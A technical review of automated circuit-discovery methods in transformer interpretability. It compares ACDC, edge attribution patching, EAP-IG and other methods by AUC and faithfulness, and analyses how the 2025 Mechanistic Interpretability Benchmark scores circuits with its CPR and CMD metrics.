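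The curve also covers many circuits with too many wrong edges to be useful. On IOI, a false positive rate of 3% means roughly 950 wrong edges, almost as many as there are edges in the key, and 97% of the horizontal axis lies beyond that point.

### Three settings, three winners

The table gives the edge-level AUCs that Conmy and colleagues reported. "Task" means the search used the task's own metric, such as the logit difference for IOI. SP stands for Subnetwork Probing.

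| Task | Search metric | ACDC, counterfactual | SP, counterfactual | HISP, counterfactual | ACDC, zero | SP, zero | HISP, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | KL | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 | 0.539 | 0.486 | 0.792 |
| IOI | Task | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 | 0.447 | 0.393 | 0.836 |
| Greater-than | KL | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 | 0.701 | 0.163 | 0.693 |
| Greater-than | Task | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 | 0.491 | 0.639 | 0.706 |
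| Docstring | KL | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 | 0.906 | 0.428 | 0.805 |
| Docstring | Task | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.821 | 0.929 | 0.482 | 0.821 |
| Tracr, proportion | Task | 0.679 | 0.525 | 0.679 | 1.000 | 0.829 | 0.679 |
| Tracr, reverse | Task | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.577 | 1.000 | 0.801 | 0.577 |

With KL divergence and counterfactual ablation, ACDC was best on all three language tasks. It averaged 0.90, compared with 0.86 for Subnetwork Probing and 0.76 for HISP. With the task metrics instead, ACDC came last, averaging 0.67, compared with 0.82 for Subnetwork Probing and 0.79 for HISP. With zero ablation, HISP had the best average under either metric, mainly because its scores hardly changed while the others fell.

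ACDC's performance may have dropped on IOI because a search that maximises the logit difference discards the negative name movers. Removing them increases that difference, but the circuit found by hand includes them. Such a search can also push the logit difference far above the full model's. Some of the IOI circuits in these experiments had logit differences above 15, compared with about 4 for the full model.

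The ablation results were the reverse on the compiled models. ACDC recovered both Tracr circuits perfectly with zeros but did poorly with counterfactual values. Conmy and colleagues randomised the position information in the counterfactual prompts to expose edges that carry only token positions, but ACDC's scores were still low. The paper's text includes list reversal among the tasks where ACDC had the best AUC, but its table has 0.200 for ACDC and 0.577 for HISP.

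The top rankings changed little when methods were scored on nodes instead of edges, which may be fairer to Subnetwork Probing and HISP because they select nodes. ACDC still led on all three language tasks with KL divergence, and Subnetwork Probing led on all three with the task metrics.

Conmy and colleagues concluded that ACDC was competitive but not robust, and that results varied too much across tasks and design choices to say which method was best in general. In the class notes *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Atkinson and Prakash (2024) rate the algorithm below the paper's underlying idea, that researchers can automate circuit discovery and test the automation against known circuits.

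### EAP against the same key

Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on the three language tasks, running ACDC with both search metrics. EAP had the largest AUC on two tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence did better on the third. EAP also had the higher average AUC and used a small fraction of the compute.

Those averages support the title of *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. The paper's further claim that EAP beats all previous methods has weaker support. For Subnetwork Probing and HISP, the claim relies on the earlier finding that ACDC had outperformed them. That was true with KL divergence but not with the task metrics, which are the only ones EAP can use.

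A later rerun gave a different order. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *PAHQ*, present a way to speed up ACDC by lowering the numerical precision of everything except the component under test. As baselines, they ran the older methods on the same tasks:

| Task | ACDC, KL | ACDC, task | SP, task | HISP, task | EAP, task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Greater-than | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
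| Docstring | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Here EAP is last on IOI, and it beats ACDC only on greater-than when both use the task metric. More surprisingly, ACDC scores much higher than it did in 2023. On IOI with the task metric, Conmy and colleagues reported 0.589 for ACDC, while *PAHQ* reports 0.97 from what it describes as the same range of thresholds. On greater-than, the figure rose from 0.461 to 0.87. Yet the figures for Subnetwork Probing and HISP on these two tasks are within 0.03 of the old ones. It is hard to put much weight on the 2023 ranking when two runs of ACDC differ by more than most pairs of methods in either table.

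*Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (O'Neill and Bui, 2024) tests a new method on the same three circuits. The method trains a small network to compress attention-head outputs into discrete codes, then looks for heads whose codes appear only when the model can do the task. It had a higher AUC than ACDC, Subnetwork Probing and HISP in every comparison except docstring edges, where ACDC had the highest. O'Neill and Bui averaged the baselines' scores over search metrics, which matters a lot for ACDC because its two IOI scores in the original ACDC paper, 0.869 and 0.589, are both well away from their average of 0.73.

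### How a poor estimate can give a good ranking

Syed and colleagues were surprised that EAP did so well, because on the docstring task it typically estimated an edge's effect at twice its actual size.

But the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score wouldn't change it. Errors in the order don't lower it either, as long as every circuit edge still scores above every edge outside the circuit. Suppose three circuit edges have true effects of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.5, EAP estimates them at 2.1, 0.9 and 1.4, and every edge outside the circuit scores less than 0.1. The AUC is a perfect 1 even though the estimates are the wrong size and two of the circuit edges are in the wrong order.

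On IOI, most EAP scores were close to zero, and edges in the hand-found circuit tended to score further from zero. Of the tens of thousands of edges outside that circuit, only six had absolute scores above 0.25. Because EAP ranks edges by absolute score, it can keep the negative name movers that ACDC discards when maximising the logit difference. This may explain part of EAP's advantage over ACDC with the task metric.

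The separation was better for some parts of the circuit than for others. Edges from the name movers and negative name movers, which act directly on the output, had clearly non-zero scores on average. Scores for edges from earlier groups, such as the heads that detect the repeated name, centred on zero. A method can therefore have a high AUC and still struggle to find the early steps of a computation.

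### Matching the key without doing the task

The answer keys also performed worse than the full models, as the ACDC paper's results already showed. On the docstring task, the full model had a mean logit difference of 0.48, while the 37-edge key had −1.6, so on average it gave a wrong answer a higher logit than the right one. ACDC found a 98-edge circuit that reached 0.32 and also had a lower KL divergence than the key, yet at least 61 of its edges count as mistakes under the AUC. The other keys came closer to the full models. The IOI circuit had a logit difference of 3.24, against the model's 4.11, and the greater-than circuit had a probability difference of 72%, against 84%.

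Hanna and colleagues tested whether a circuit that agrees with the hand-found one necessarily preserves the model's behaviour. They took the smallest EAP circuit for IOI that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-found circuit. Its faithfulness was 0%, no better than ablating everything. The corresponding circuit for greater-than was 51% faithful.

Node overlap counts a head as found whenever the circuit includes it, whatever the head is connected to, so a circuit can score well by containing the right heads even if it lacks the edges that bring them their input. Syed and colleagues based their AUCs on edges, so the 0% figure does not directly contradict them.

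Counting edges has a milder form of the same weakness, though, because it treats all edges as equally important. Hanna and colleagues found an example in subject–verb agreement, where the model must continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb such as "are". At about 250 edges, EAP's circuit shared more nodes and edges with the activation patching circuit than EAP-IG's did. Yet EAP-IG's circuit was quite faithful, while EAP's was not. The likely reason is that EAP missed a single edge, from the token embeddings to the first MLP block, and one edge in 250 changes the overlap by less than half a percentage point.

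### Faithfulness on six tasks

Hanna and colleagues then compared EAP, EAP-IG and exact activation patching by faithfulness alone, on six tasks in GPT-2 Small. For each method, they built circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges, and went up to 2,000 when no method had found a faithful circuit with 1,000 or fewer. They aimed for at least 85% faithfulness with 1–2% of the model's edges.

| Task | Example | Result |
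|---|---|---|
| IOI | "… John gave a bottle of milk to" → "Mary" | Patching soon passed 0.8; EAP and EAP-IG levelled off near 0.6 |
| Gender bias | "The nurse said that" → "she" | Patching led up to 500 edges; EAP and EAP-IG also exceeded 0.8 |
| Greater-than | "… from the year 1741 to the year 17" → "42" or higher | EAP-IG led EAP by about 0.1 in small circuits |
| Capital–country | "Tirana, the capital of" → "Albania" | EAP-IG led EAP by 0.2 or more at every size |
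| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" → "are" | EAP had no faithfulness below 1,000 edges; the other methods avoided this failure |
| Hypernymy (naming a category) | "diamonds, and other" → "gems" | At 2,000 edges, EAP-IG with KL was fully faithful and EAP about halfway there |

EAP-IG with the task metric matched or beat EAP on every task. On subject–verb agreement, deleting the nodes without inputs or outputs left nothing of EAP's 100-edge and 200-edge circuits.

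Exact patching was clearly better on IOI and gender bias, though on IOI only with the logit difference, not with KL divergence. It had no clear lead on greater-than and capital–country, and on hypernymy its circuits were never as faithful as those EAP-IG found with KL divergence. Hanna and colleagues are cautious about the hypernymy result because a circuit may score well by leaving out heads that work against the right answer.

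EAP-IG seems to have outperformed EAP because it ranked the most important edges more accurately. Its ranking was closer to that of exact patching only for roughly the top 50 edges, and EAP's was closer across the full ranking. But most of the 32,491 edges are irrelevant to any given task, so their order matters little. EAP-IG's scores also correlated more strongly with the exact patching effects (above 0.8 on every task), although both methods' estimates had large errors of about equal size.

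The integration in EAP-IG may be less important than the name suggests. Hanna and colleagues also tried a simple baseline that averages the gradients from the clean and counterfactual prompts. Five-step EAP-IG beat it only on subject–verb agreement. A slower variant of EAP-IG that interpolates activations instead of inputs performed about as well. EAP-IG again did better than EAP on GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and Pythia-2.8B, but exact patching required too much compute to include in those tests.

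### Why comparisons moved to preserved behaviour

Conmy and colleagues had no complete reference circuit for their induction task, so they instead tested how well each circuit preserved the full model's behaviour, plotting its KL divergence from the full model against its number of edges. ACDC had a slight advantage above 20 edges. Syed and colleagues acknowledged that researchers can measure overlap with human-found circuits only on tasks that someone has already worked out, and that those circuits contain errors.

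By mid-2024, papers on new methods were reporting both agreement with manual circuits and faithfulness. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) adds faithfulness explicitly to make up for imperfect manual circuits, and also checks that its circuits outperform random ones. In 2025, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark scored methods on pretrained language models by faithfulness alone.

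Faithfulness can't entirely replace overlap. As the hypernymy result suggests, a circuit may preserve the model's performance while omitting components that lower it, and comparison with a careful reference circuit would reveal the omission. Hanna and colleagues therefore accept overlap as a possible check on completeness, though they would prefer one that needs no reference. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, still use edge AUROC as their main score, but on models whose circuits are known by construction. They know of no established way to get provably correct circuits for real-world transformers.

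Overlap is also useful for comparing two circuits when neither is the reference. In a 1.4-billion-parameter model, Makou and colleagues found that the ACDC and EAP-IG circuits for a copying task shared only 28% of their combined edges. The methods therefore disagree, but choosing between their circuits requires a behavioural test.

Across tasks, Hanna and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.86) between two circuits' node overlap and how well one circuit performs the other's task. Much of this correlation comes from pairs with almost no overlap, which fail on each other's tasks, and near-identical pairs, which succeed. For pairs in between, overlap predicts little. For example, the capital–country and hypernymy circuits share 58% of their combined nodes. The hypernymy circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on capital–country, but the capital–country circuit reached only 0.2 on hypernymy.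 A symmetric measure of overlap can't capture this difference because it gives the same value in both directions. Hanna and colleagues suggest weighting each edge by its importance, which would require researchers to publish edge scores along with their circuits.

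## How does the 2025 Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark turn circuits into a score?

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) fixes most of the choices that made earlier comparisons hard to reconcile. Mueller and colleagues supply the models, the prompts and a counterfactual for every prompt, and they ablate everything outside a circuit in the same way for every method. The method only has to rank the model's edges. MIB then turns the ranking into circuits of increasing size, measures the faithfulness of each, and combines the results into one number. It does this under two scoring rules, CPR and CMD. (A second track of the benchmark is about locating concepts in a model's activations and does not involve circuits.)

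### Tasks, models and prompt pairs

The circuit track has four tasks, one of them at two levels of difficulty. Mueller and colleagues chose IOI and arithmetic because researchers had already studied them extensively, and the two multiple-choice tasks because researchers had studied them less.

| Task | What the model has to do | Counterfactual prompt | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Complete "… John gave an apple to" with "Mary" | The other name repeats, so the answer is "John" | All four |
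| Arithmetic | Add or subtract two numbers of up to two digits | A problem with a different result | Llama-3.1 |
| MCQA | Read "A box is brown", then pick the letter next to "brown" from four colours | The correct option has a different letter | Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 |
| ARC Easy | Answer a grade-school science question with four options | The correct option has a different letter | Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 |
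| ARC Challenge | The same, with harder questions | The correct option has a different letter | Llama-3.1 |

MCQA (multiple-choice question answering) is a synthetic task. The prompt contains the answer, so the model needs no outside knowledge and the task tests only whether it can match an option to its letter. ARC (the AI2 Reasoning Challenge) has the same format but also requires some scientific knowledge.

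The four models are GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters), Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Google's Gemma-2 2B and Meta's Llama-3.1 8B. MIB uses only 11 of the 20 possible combinations of these models with the five task columns. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a competition that used the benchmark, says a combination is included only if the model reaches at least 75% accuracy on the task. This rule makes sense because if a model can't do the task, the denominator of the faithfulness ratio is close to zero, and small changes in a circuit cause very large swings in its score.

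The rule also means that harder tasks are tested on larger models. Only Llama-3.1 has results on every task, and only IOI has results for every model. If two methods swap ranks between IOI in GPT-2 Small and ARC Challenge in Llama-3.1, either the task or the model could be the reason.

In every task, the counterfactual has its own correct answer, and the logit difference compares that answer with the original one. Ablation therefore pushes the model towards a specific wrong answer rather than just making it uncertain.

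Each dataset has a training split for finding circuits, a validation split for tuning the method, and two test sets:

| Dataset | Training | Validation | Public test | Private test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Addition | 34,400 | 4,920 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Subtraction | 17,400 | 2,484 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| MCQA | 110 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| ARC Easy | 2,251 | 570 | 1,188 | 1,188 |
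| ARC Challenge | 1,119 | 299 | 586 | 586 |

Researchers can run the public test themselves. For the private test, they upload their circuits to a leaderboard, which evaluates the circuits on prompts the researchers have not seen. The private IOI prompts also use names and objects that do not appear in the public training and test sets, so a circuit that works only for particular names should do worse there. MCQA is by far the smallest dataset, with only 50 prompts in each test set.

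### From a ranking to a circuit

A submission can be a list of edge scores or a set of finished circuits. The permitted circuit sizes are 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the model's edges. A tenth size, 100%, needs no submission because the whole model has a faithfulness of 1 by definition.

When a submission contains scores, Arad and colleagues select the highest-scoring components up to each circuit size. This can include edges that have no effect. If the circuit includes an edge out of a head but no edge into it, the head receives only counterfactual inputs and produces its counterfactual output, so the edge carries the same value as if it had been ablated. A greedy search back from the model's output selects fewer of these edges.

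Published descriptions differ on which construction MIB used for its baselines. Mueller and colleagues describe taking the top n edges for every method except information flow routes. But Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), several of whom also worked on MIB, say in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* that the benchmark uses the greedy algorithm. Their greedy EAP-IG baseline has a CPR of 5.6 on the public test for IOI in Gemma-2, while Arad and colleagues list 3.2 for EAP-IG-inputs on the private test. The construction rule may not explain this gap, because the tests differ and Nikankin and colleagues' own method shows a similar drop between the two sources, from 5.5 to 3.0.

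Nikankin and colleagues also tried an exact optimiser, which finds the connected circuit with the highest total score. Its circuits scored much higher than those from the greedy search but were only slightly more faithful. They take this as a sign that the edge scores are the main weakness.

The sign of the scores matters more. MIB builds the circuits for CPR by ranking edges by signed score, and those for CMD by ranking them by absolute score. Suppose a model has four edges whose effects add together, with A contributing 0.9 of the model's behaviour, B −0.6, C 0.5 and D 0.2, for a total of 1.

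| Edges kept | By signed score | Faithfulness | By absolute score | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.9 | A | 0.9 |
| 2 | A, C | 1.4 | A, B | 0.3 |
| 3 | A, C, D | 1.6 | A, B, C | 0.8 |
| 4 | All | 1.0 | All | 1.0 |

The signed ranking adds B last, so it gives the highest faithfulness at every size, which CPR rewards. CMD rewards faithfulness close to 1, which also requires edges that work against the right answer. With three edges, the absolute ranking's faithfulness differs from 1 by 0.2 and the signed ranking's by 0.6.

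At two edges, however, the absolute ranking is off by 0.7 and the signed one by only 0.4. The absolute ranking is correct, since B is the second most influential edge, but including B makes CMD worse. A method that is better at finding negative components can therefore get a worse CMD. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) object to the rule for this reason in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, although they follow it in their own evaluation.

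Nikankin and colleagues address the same problem by reserving a fixed share of each circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores and filling the rest by absolute score. If the share is two thirds, rounded up to a whole edge, the one-edge circuit in the example contains A, the two-edge circuit contains A and C, and the three-edge circuit contains A, C and B. The errors are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2, and their total is smaller than under either simple ranking. However, the share had to be tuned separately for each model and task.

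### Counting the size of a circuit

To compare methods that select neurons with methods that select edges, MIB counts each neuron as a fraction of its component's outgoing edges. The formula for this weighted edge count is

|C| = Σ |N(u) ∩ N(C)| / |N(u)|,

where the sum runs over the circuit's edges from a node u to a node v, N(u) is the set of neurons in u's output, and N(C) is the set of neurons in the circuit. Dividing |C| by the number of edges in the model gives the circuit's size as a percentage. If a method selects edges, every fraction is 1 and the formula simply counts them.

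How much a neuron adds to a circuit's size depends heavily on its layer. In GPT-2 Small, each component's output has 768 entries. A first-layer head has 409 outgoing edges, so one of its neurons counts as about half an edge. A last-layer head has only two, one to the MLP block of its own layer and one to the output, so one of its neurons counts as 0.003 of an edge. The smallest circuits have room for either all 12 heads of the last layer or only 8% of one head in the first. It is therefore hard for neuron-level methods to fit the early steps of a computation into a small circuit, even if they have found the right ones.

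This count is a fair measure of how many connections remain, since an early head feeds hundreds of later inputs, but it is less useful for judging how many parts someone will have to study.

### Two areas under one curve

Let k be the size of a circuit as a share of the model's edges, and f(k) its faithfulness. The two scores are

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk,

with both integrals running from k = 0 to k = 1. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1. Zero is best, and it means that every circuit matches the full model.

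MIB has f at only ten sizes, k₁ = 0.001 to k₁₀ = 1, so it joins neighbouring points with straight lines and adds up the areas of the resulting trapezoids:

CPR ≈ Σ (kᵢ₊₁ − kᵢ) · (fᵢ + fᵢ₊₁) / 2.

CMD uses the same sum with |1 − f| in place of f. Rearranging the sum gives each size a fixed weight, equal to half the combined width of the intervals on either side of it. The table applies these weights to a hypothetical method that finds nothing useful at the two smallest sizes and improves steadily until it matches the full model at 10%.

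| Size | Edges in GPT-2 Small | f | Weight | Adds to CPR | Adds to CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 32 | 0 | 0.0005 | 0 | 0.0005 |
| 0.2% | 64 | 0 | 0.0020 | 0 | 0.0020 |
| 0.5% | 162 | 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.0004 | 0.0036 |
| 1% | 324 | 0.3 | 0.0075 | 0.0023 | 0.0053 |
| 2% | 649 | 0.6 | 0.0200 | 0.0120 | 0.0080 |
| 5% | 1,624 | 0.9 | 0.0400 | 0.0360 | 0.0040 |
| 10% | 3,249 | 1 | 0.0750 | 0.0750 | 0 |
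| 20% | 6,498 | 1 | 0.2000 | 0.2000 | 0 |
| 50% | 16,245 | 1 | 0.4000 | 0.4000 | 0 |
| 100% | 32,491 | 1 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0 |
| Total | | | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.023 |

A method whose circuits were perfect from 0.1% of edges onwards would have a CMD of 0 and a CPR of 0.999. It would reproduce the behaviour with 32 edges of GPT-2 Small, while the other method recovers only 30% of it with 324, but their scores would differ by only 0.023.

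This is because the four smallest circuit sizes together have 1.4% of the total weight, while the circuit containing half the model has 40%. The full model, which is the same for every method, has another 25%.

### What a random ranking scores

A random ranking is the natural baseline, and its score can be estimated by arithmetic. A circuit of randomly chosen edges usually breaks every path that matters, so assume that f is 0 at every size up to 50% and 1 for the full model. Only the last trapezoid then adds area under the curve. It is 0.5 wide with an average height of 0.5, so CPR is 0.25. CMD is 0.499 for the sizes up to 50% plus 0.25 for the last interval, or about 0.75.

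The published values are close to this. Edin and colleagues list CPRs between 0.25 and 0.32 for random circuits, and Arad and colleagues list CMDs between 0.68 and 0.75. Arad and colleagues describe the calculation only as a Riemann sum, but these values show that MIB averages the values at the two ends of each interval. Averaging gives a random CPR of 0.25, whereas using only the left end would give 0 and using only the right end would give 0.5.

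The higher CPRs, 0.30 to 0.32, are all for Gemma-2. At a weight of 0.4, a random half of that model's edges would need a faithfulness of only about 0.12 to 0.18 to produce them.

A CPR of 0.25 is therefore no better than random. The random score comes from the straight line between the 50% circuit and the full model, where MIB makes no measurements. If a random circuit with 75% of the edges also had a faithfulness of 0, including it would cut the random CPR to 0.125. *Query Circuits* (2025), which adapts circuit discovery to individual prompts, notes that measuring more sizes gives a more precise CMD. Under MIB's weights, extra sizes would help most above 20%, where only two measured circuits and the full model cover four fifths of the axis.

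### Scores above 1

CPR has no fixed maximum because faithfulness has none. In the four-edge example, the circuit without B had a faithfulness of 1.6. The highest possible f in such an additive model is the sum of the positive effects divided by the sum of all effects. If the positive effects add up to 10 and the negative ones to −8, a circuit of only the positive edges has f = 10/2 = 5. CPR can therefore be much higher in a model whose effects mostly cancel out than in one whose effects mostly have the same sign, so a CPR of 2 on one task is not comparable with a CPR of 2 on another.

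A CPR well above 1 requires f to be far above 1 over a wide range of circuit sizes. The full model always adds 0.25 to the score, so the 3.2 for EAP-IG-inputs on IOI in Gemma-2 means the submitted circuits had an average f of about 3.9, weighted by size. If the full model had a logit difference of 4 and the fully ablated model −4, as in the invented activation patching example, a circuit with f = 3.9 would have a logit difference of about 27, favoring "Mary" far more strongly than the full model does.

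CPR rewards this excess, while CMD counts it as an error. For any one set of circuits,

CPR + CMD = 0.999 + 2 × (area above 1),

so if f never exceeds 1, the two scores contain the same information and would rank methods identically. They can disagree only through overshoot or through the different circuits that MIB builds for each. The second possibility also means that one can't apply the formula to a published CPR and CMD to work out how much a method overshoots.

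Mueller and colleagues introduced two scores because some researchers want a subgraph that performs the task well, while others want one that replicates the model, including its failures. Averaging the scores would hide this difference, since a circuit that outperforms the full model improves the first score but worsens the second, CMD. Using two scores seems right, although CMD is more relevant for explaining a model. They also point out that faithfulness has no clear lower or upper bound, which is one reason they added a fifth model with a circuit trained into it.

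### Does the average over sizes measure the right thing?

The choice of a single size or faithfulness cutoff can decide a comparison. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) shows this with two models rather than two methods. It uses EAP-IG to find IOI circuits in a standard fine-tuned model and an adversarially trained one. Both models reach 85% faithfulness with the same number of edges, so they tie at that cutoff. Beyond it, the standard model's faithfulness curve flattens while the other's keeps rising steeply, so the standard model needs a much larger circuit to get close to 100%. The area under the curve, however, favours the standard model.

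Integrating over circuit sizes avoids choosing a cutoff but requires choosing how to weight the sizes, and MIB's weights are hard to defend for a field that wants small circuits. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) object that going from 1% to 2% of the components counts as much as going from 50% to 51%, by which point nearly every ranking has already recovered the behaviour.

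The problem can reverse a comparison between methods. Suppose a second invented method finds perfect circuits at every size except 50%, where f is 0.94. Its CMD is 0.4 × 0.06 = 0.024, slightly worse than the 0.023 of the method in the table. Yet anyone hoping to understand the circuit would prefer the second method, because its 32-edge circuit already does everything the model does.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose a summary that uses a logarithmic scale for circuit size. The ranges from 0.1% to 1%, 1% to 10%, and 10% to 100% are equally wide on this scale, so each gets a third of the weight. The recalculated distance from the full model, divided by the total width, is 0.40 for the method in the table and 0.007 for the second method.

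A logarithmic scale is not neutral either, because it has to start above zero and the score depends heavily on where it starts. Starting at 0.01% instead of 0.1% would give a quarter of the weight to circuits that, in GPT-2 Small, range from three edges or fewer up to 32. MIB's linear scale hardly depends on its starting point, and CPR is roughly the expected faithfulness of a circuit whose size is drawn at random between nothing and the whole model. Few people want a circuit of random size, but CPR is still a reasonable summary of a ranking as a whole.

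The same percentage also means a different number of edges in each model. Llama-3.1 8B (32 layers of 32 heads) has about 1.6 million edges, counted the same way as in GPT-2 Small, so MIB's smallest circuit there has about 1,600. A 1% circuit has about 16,000, nearly half as many as all of GPT-2 Small. In the larger models, even the circuit sizes that barely affect MIB's score are therefore too big for a person to trace edge by edge.

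## Which methods lead the benchmark, and does the order hold across tasks and models?

Mueller and colleagues conclude from their own baselines that EAP-IG-inputs performs best on average, and describe EAP-IG-activations, plain EAP and UGS as competitive. The table gives their CMD scores on the public test set. Zero is best, and a method whose circuits recover nothing scores about 0.75. The attribution methods, exact patching and UGS all used counterfactual ablation during discovery. A dash means the method needed too much time or memory.

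| Setting | EAP-IG-inputs | EAP-IG-activations | EAP | EActP | UGS | NAP-IG | NAP | IFR | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.06 | – | – | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| IOI, Llama-3.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
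| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| MCQA, Qwen-2.5 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| MCQA, Gemma-2 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 | – | – | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| MCQA, Llama-3.1 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.09 | – | – | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| ARC Easy, Gemma-2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | – | – | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| ARC Easy, Llama-3.1 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.11 | – | – | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
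| ARC Challenge, Llama-3.1 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.18 | – | – | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Mean | 0.068 | 0.095 | 0.075 | – | – | 0.320 | 0.394 | 0.606 | 0.724 |

The means in the last row are calculated here from the published two-decimal scores. Edin and colleagues, who reprint the table, give averages of 0.07 for EAP-IG-inputs, 0.08 for EAP and 0.10 for EAP-IG-activations.

These methods no longer top the official leaderboard on CPR, the benchmark's other metric. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) report in *Matryoshka attribution* that MAttr, a learned mask, ranks first there. But Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that MAttr's released circuits did poorly on CMD.

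### How firm is the lead of EAP-IG-inputs?

EAP-IG-inputs beats plain EAP in four of the eleven settings, loses in three and ties in four. Its scores total 0.08 less than EAP's (lower is better), but on IOI in Qwen-2.5 alone it scores 0.13 lower. Across the other ten settings combined, EAP is slightly ahead.

The average also depends on how one weights the settings. Five of the eleven use Llama-3.1 and four use IOI, because MIB includes only model-task pairs in which the model can do the task. The next table, also calculated for this report, shows the results under other weightings.

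| Settings averaged | EAP-IG-inputs | EAP-IG-activations | EAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven | 0.068 | 0.095 | 0.075 |
| All except IOI in Qwen-2.5 | 0.073 | 0.103 | 0.068 |
| Llama-3.1 only | 0.096 | 0.162 | 0.080 |
| The three smaller models only | 0.045 | 0.038 | 0.072 |
| Each model counted equally | 0.056 | 0.067 | 0.070 |
| Each task counted equally | 0.083 | 0.129 | 0.082 |

Plain EAP leads on Llama-3.1 and EAP-IG-activations leads on the smaller models, but EAP-IG-inputs ranks first overall because it is second in both groups. EAP's lead on Llama-3.1 does not hold on the private test set, where EAP-IG-inputs is ahead.

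The worst results of EAP-IG-inputs make a stronger case for it than its average does. It is within 0.05 of the best method in every setting, while plain EAP is 0.14 behind on IOI in Qwen-2.5 and EAP-IG-activations is 0.19 behind on both ARC tasks in Llama-3.1. EAP-IG-inputs is therefore the safest choice for a new task that has no results yet.

The extra computation for integrated gradients doesn't reliably improve the score. EAP-IG-activations uses 160 interpolation steps on Llama-3.1, compared with five for EAP-IG-inputs, and it has the worst average of the three on that model.

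Researchers who work with a single model can reach a different conclusion about which methods are best. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests a new gradient rule on only the Llama-3.1 part of the benchmark and treats plain EAP and EAP-IG-inputs as MIB's two best attribution methods. On the smaller models, EAP-IG-activations would have been a stronger baseline than either.

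### Changing the model and changing the task

IOI is the only task with results for all four models. In all four, EAP-IG-activations is at least as good as EAP-IG-inputs, which is at least as good as plain EAP. The three methods tie in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1, so the evidence for this order comes only from Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2.

On MCQA, a different method ranks first in each model: EAP-IG-activations in Qwen-2.5, EAP-IG-inputs in Gemma-2 and plain EAP in Llama-3.1. Some of this variation may be noise, because MCQA's public test set has only 50 prompts.

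On ARC Easy, the three methods tie in Gemma-2, each with a CMD of 0.04 (lower is better), but not in Llama-3.1. There, plain EAP and EAP-IG-inputs score 0.11, while EAP-IG-activations scores 0.30. Llama-3.1 has an accuracy of 93% on this task, against 79% for Gemma-2, so low accuracy does not account for its higher CMD. Mueller and colleagues do not explain why EAP-IG-activations does so much worse in Llama-3.1.

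On Llama-3.1, how well any method does depends heavily on the task. The best score (lower is better) is 0.01 on IOI, 0.00 on arithmetic, 0.09 on MCQA, 0.11 on ARC Easy and 0.18 on ARC Challenge. Interpretability researchers have studied IOI and arithmetic for years, and these two tasks leave almost no room to tell good methods apart on this model. The differences appear on the multiple-choice tasks, where a new method also has the most room to improve.

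The leading methods may benefit from the small number of prompt templates used in both IOI and arithmetic, since the same information tends to appear in similar places from one prompt to the next. ARC questions vary in length and content, and a single set of edges has to work for all of them. This would make ARC harder for every method that averages its scores over prompts, but it would not explain why Gemma-2 is so much easier than Llama-3.1.

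### What holds in every setting

The leading group of methods is much more stable than the order within it. With counterfactual ablation, all three versions of edge attribution beat IFR, random selection and both node-level methods in all eleven settings. The gap is smallest on IOI in Qwen-2.5, where plain EAP scores 0.15 and NAP-IG 0.20. It is usually far larger, as on ARC Easy in Gemma-2, where edge attribution scores 0.04 and the best method outside that family 0.28.

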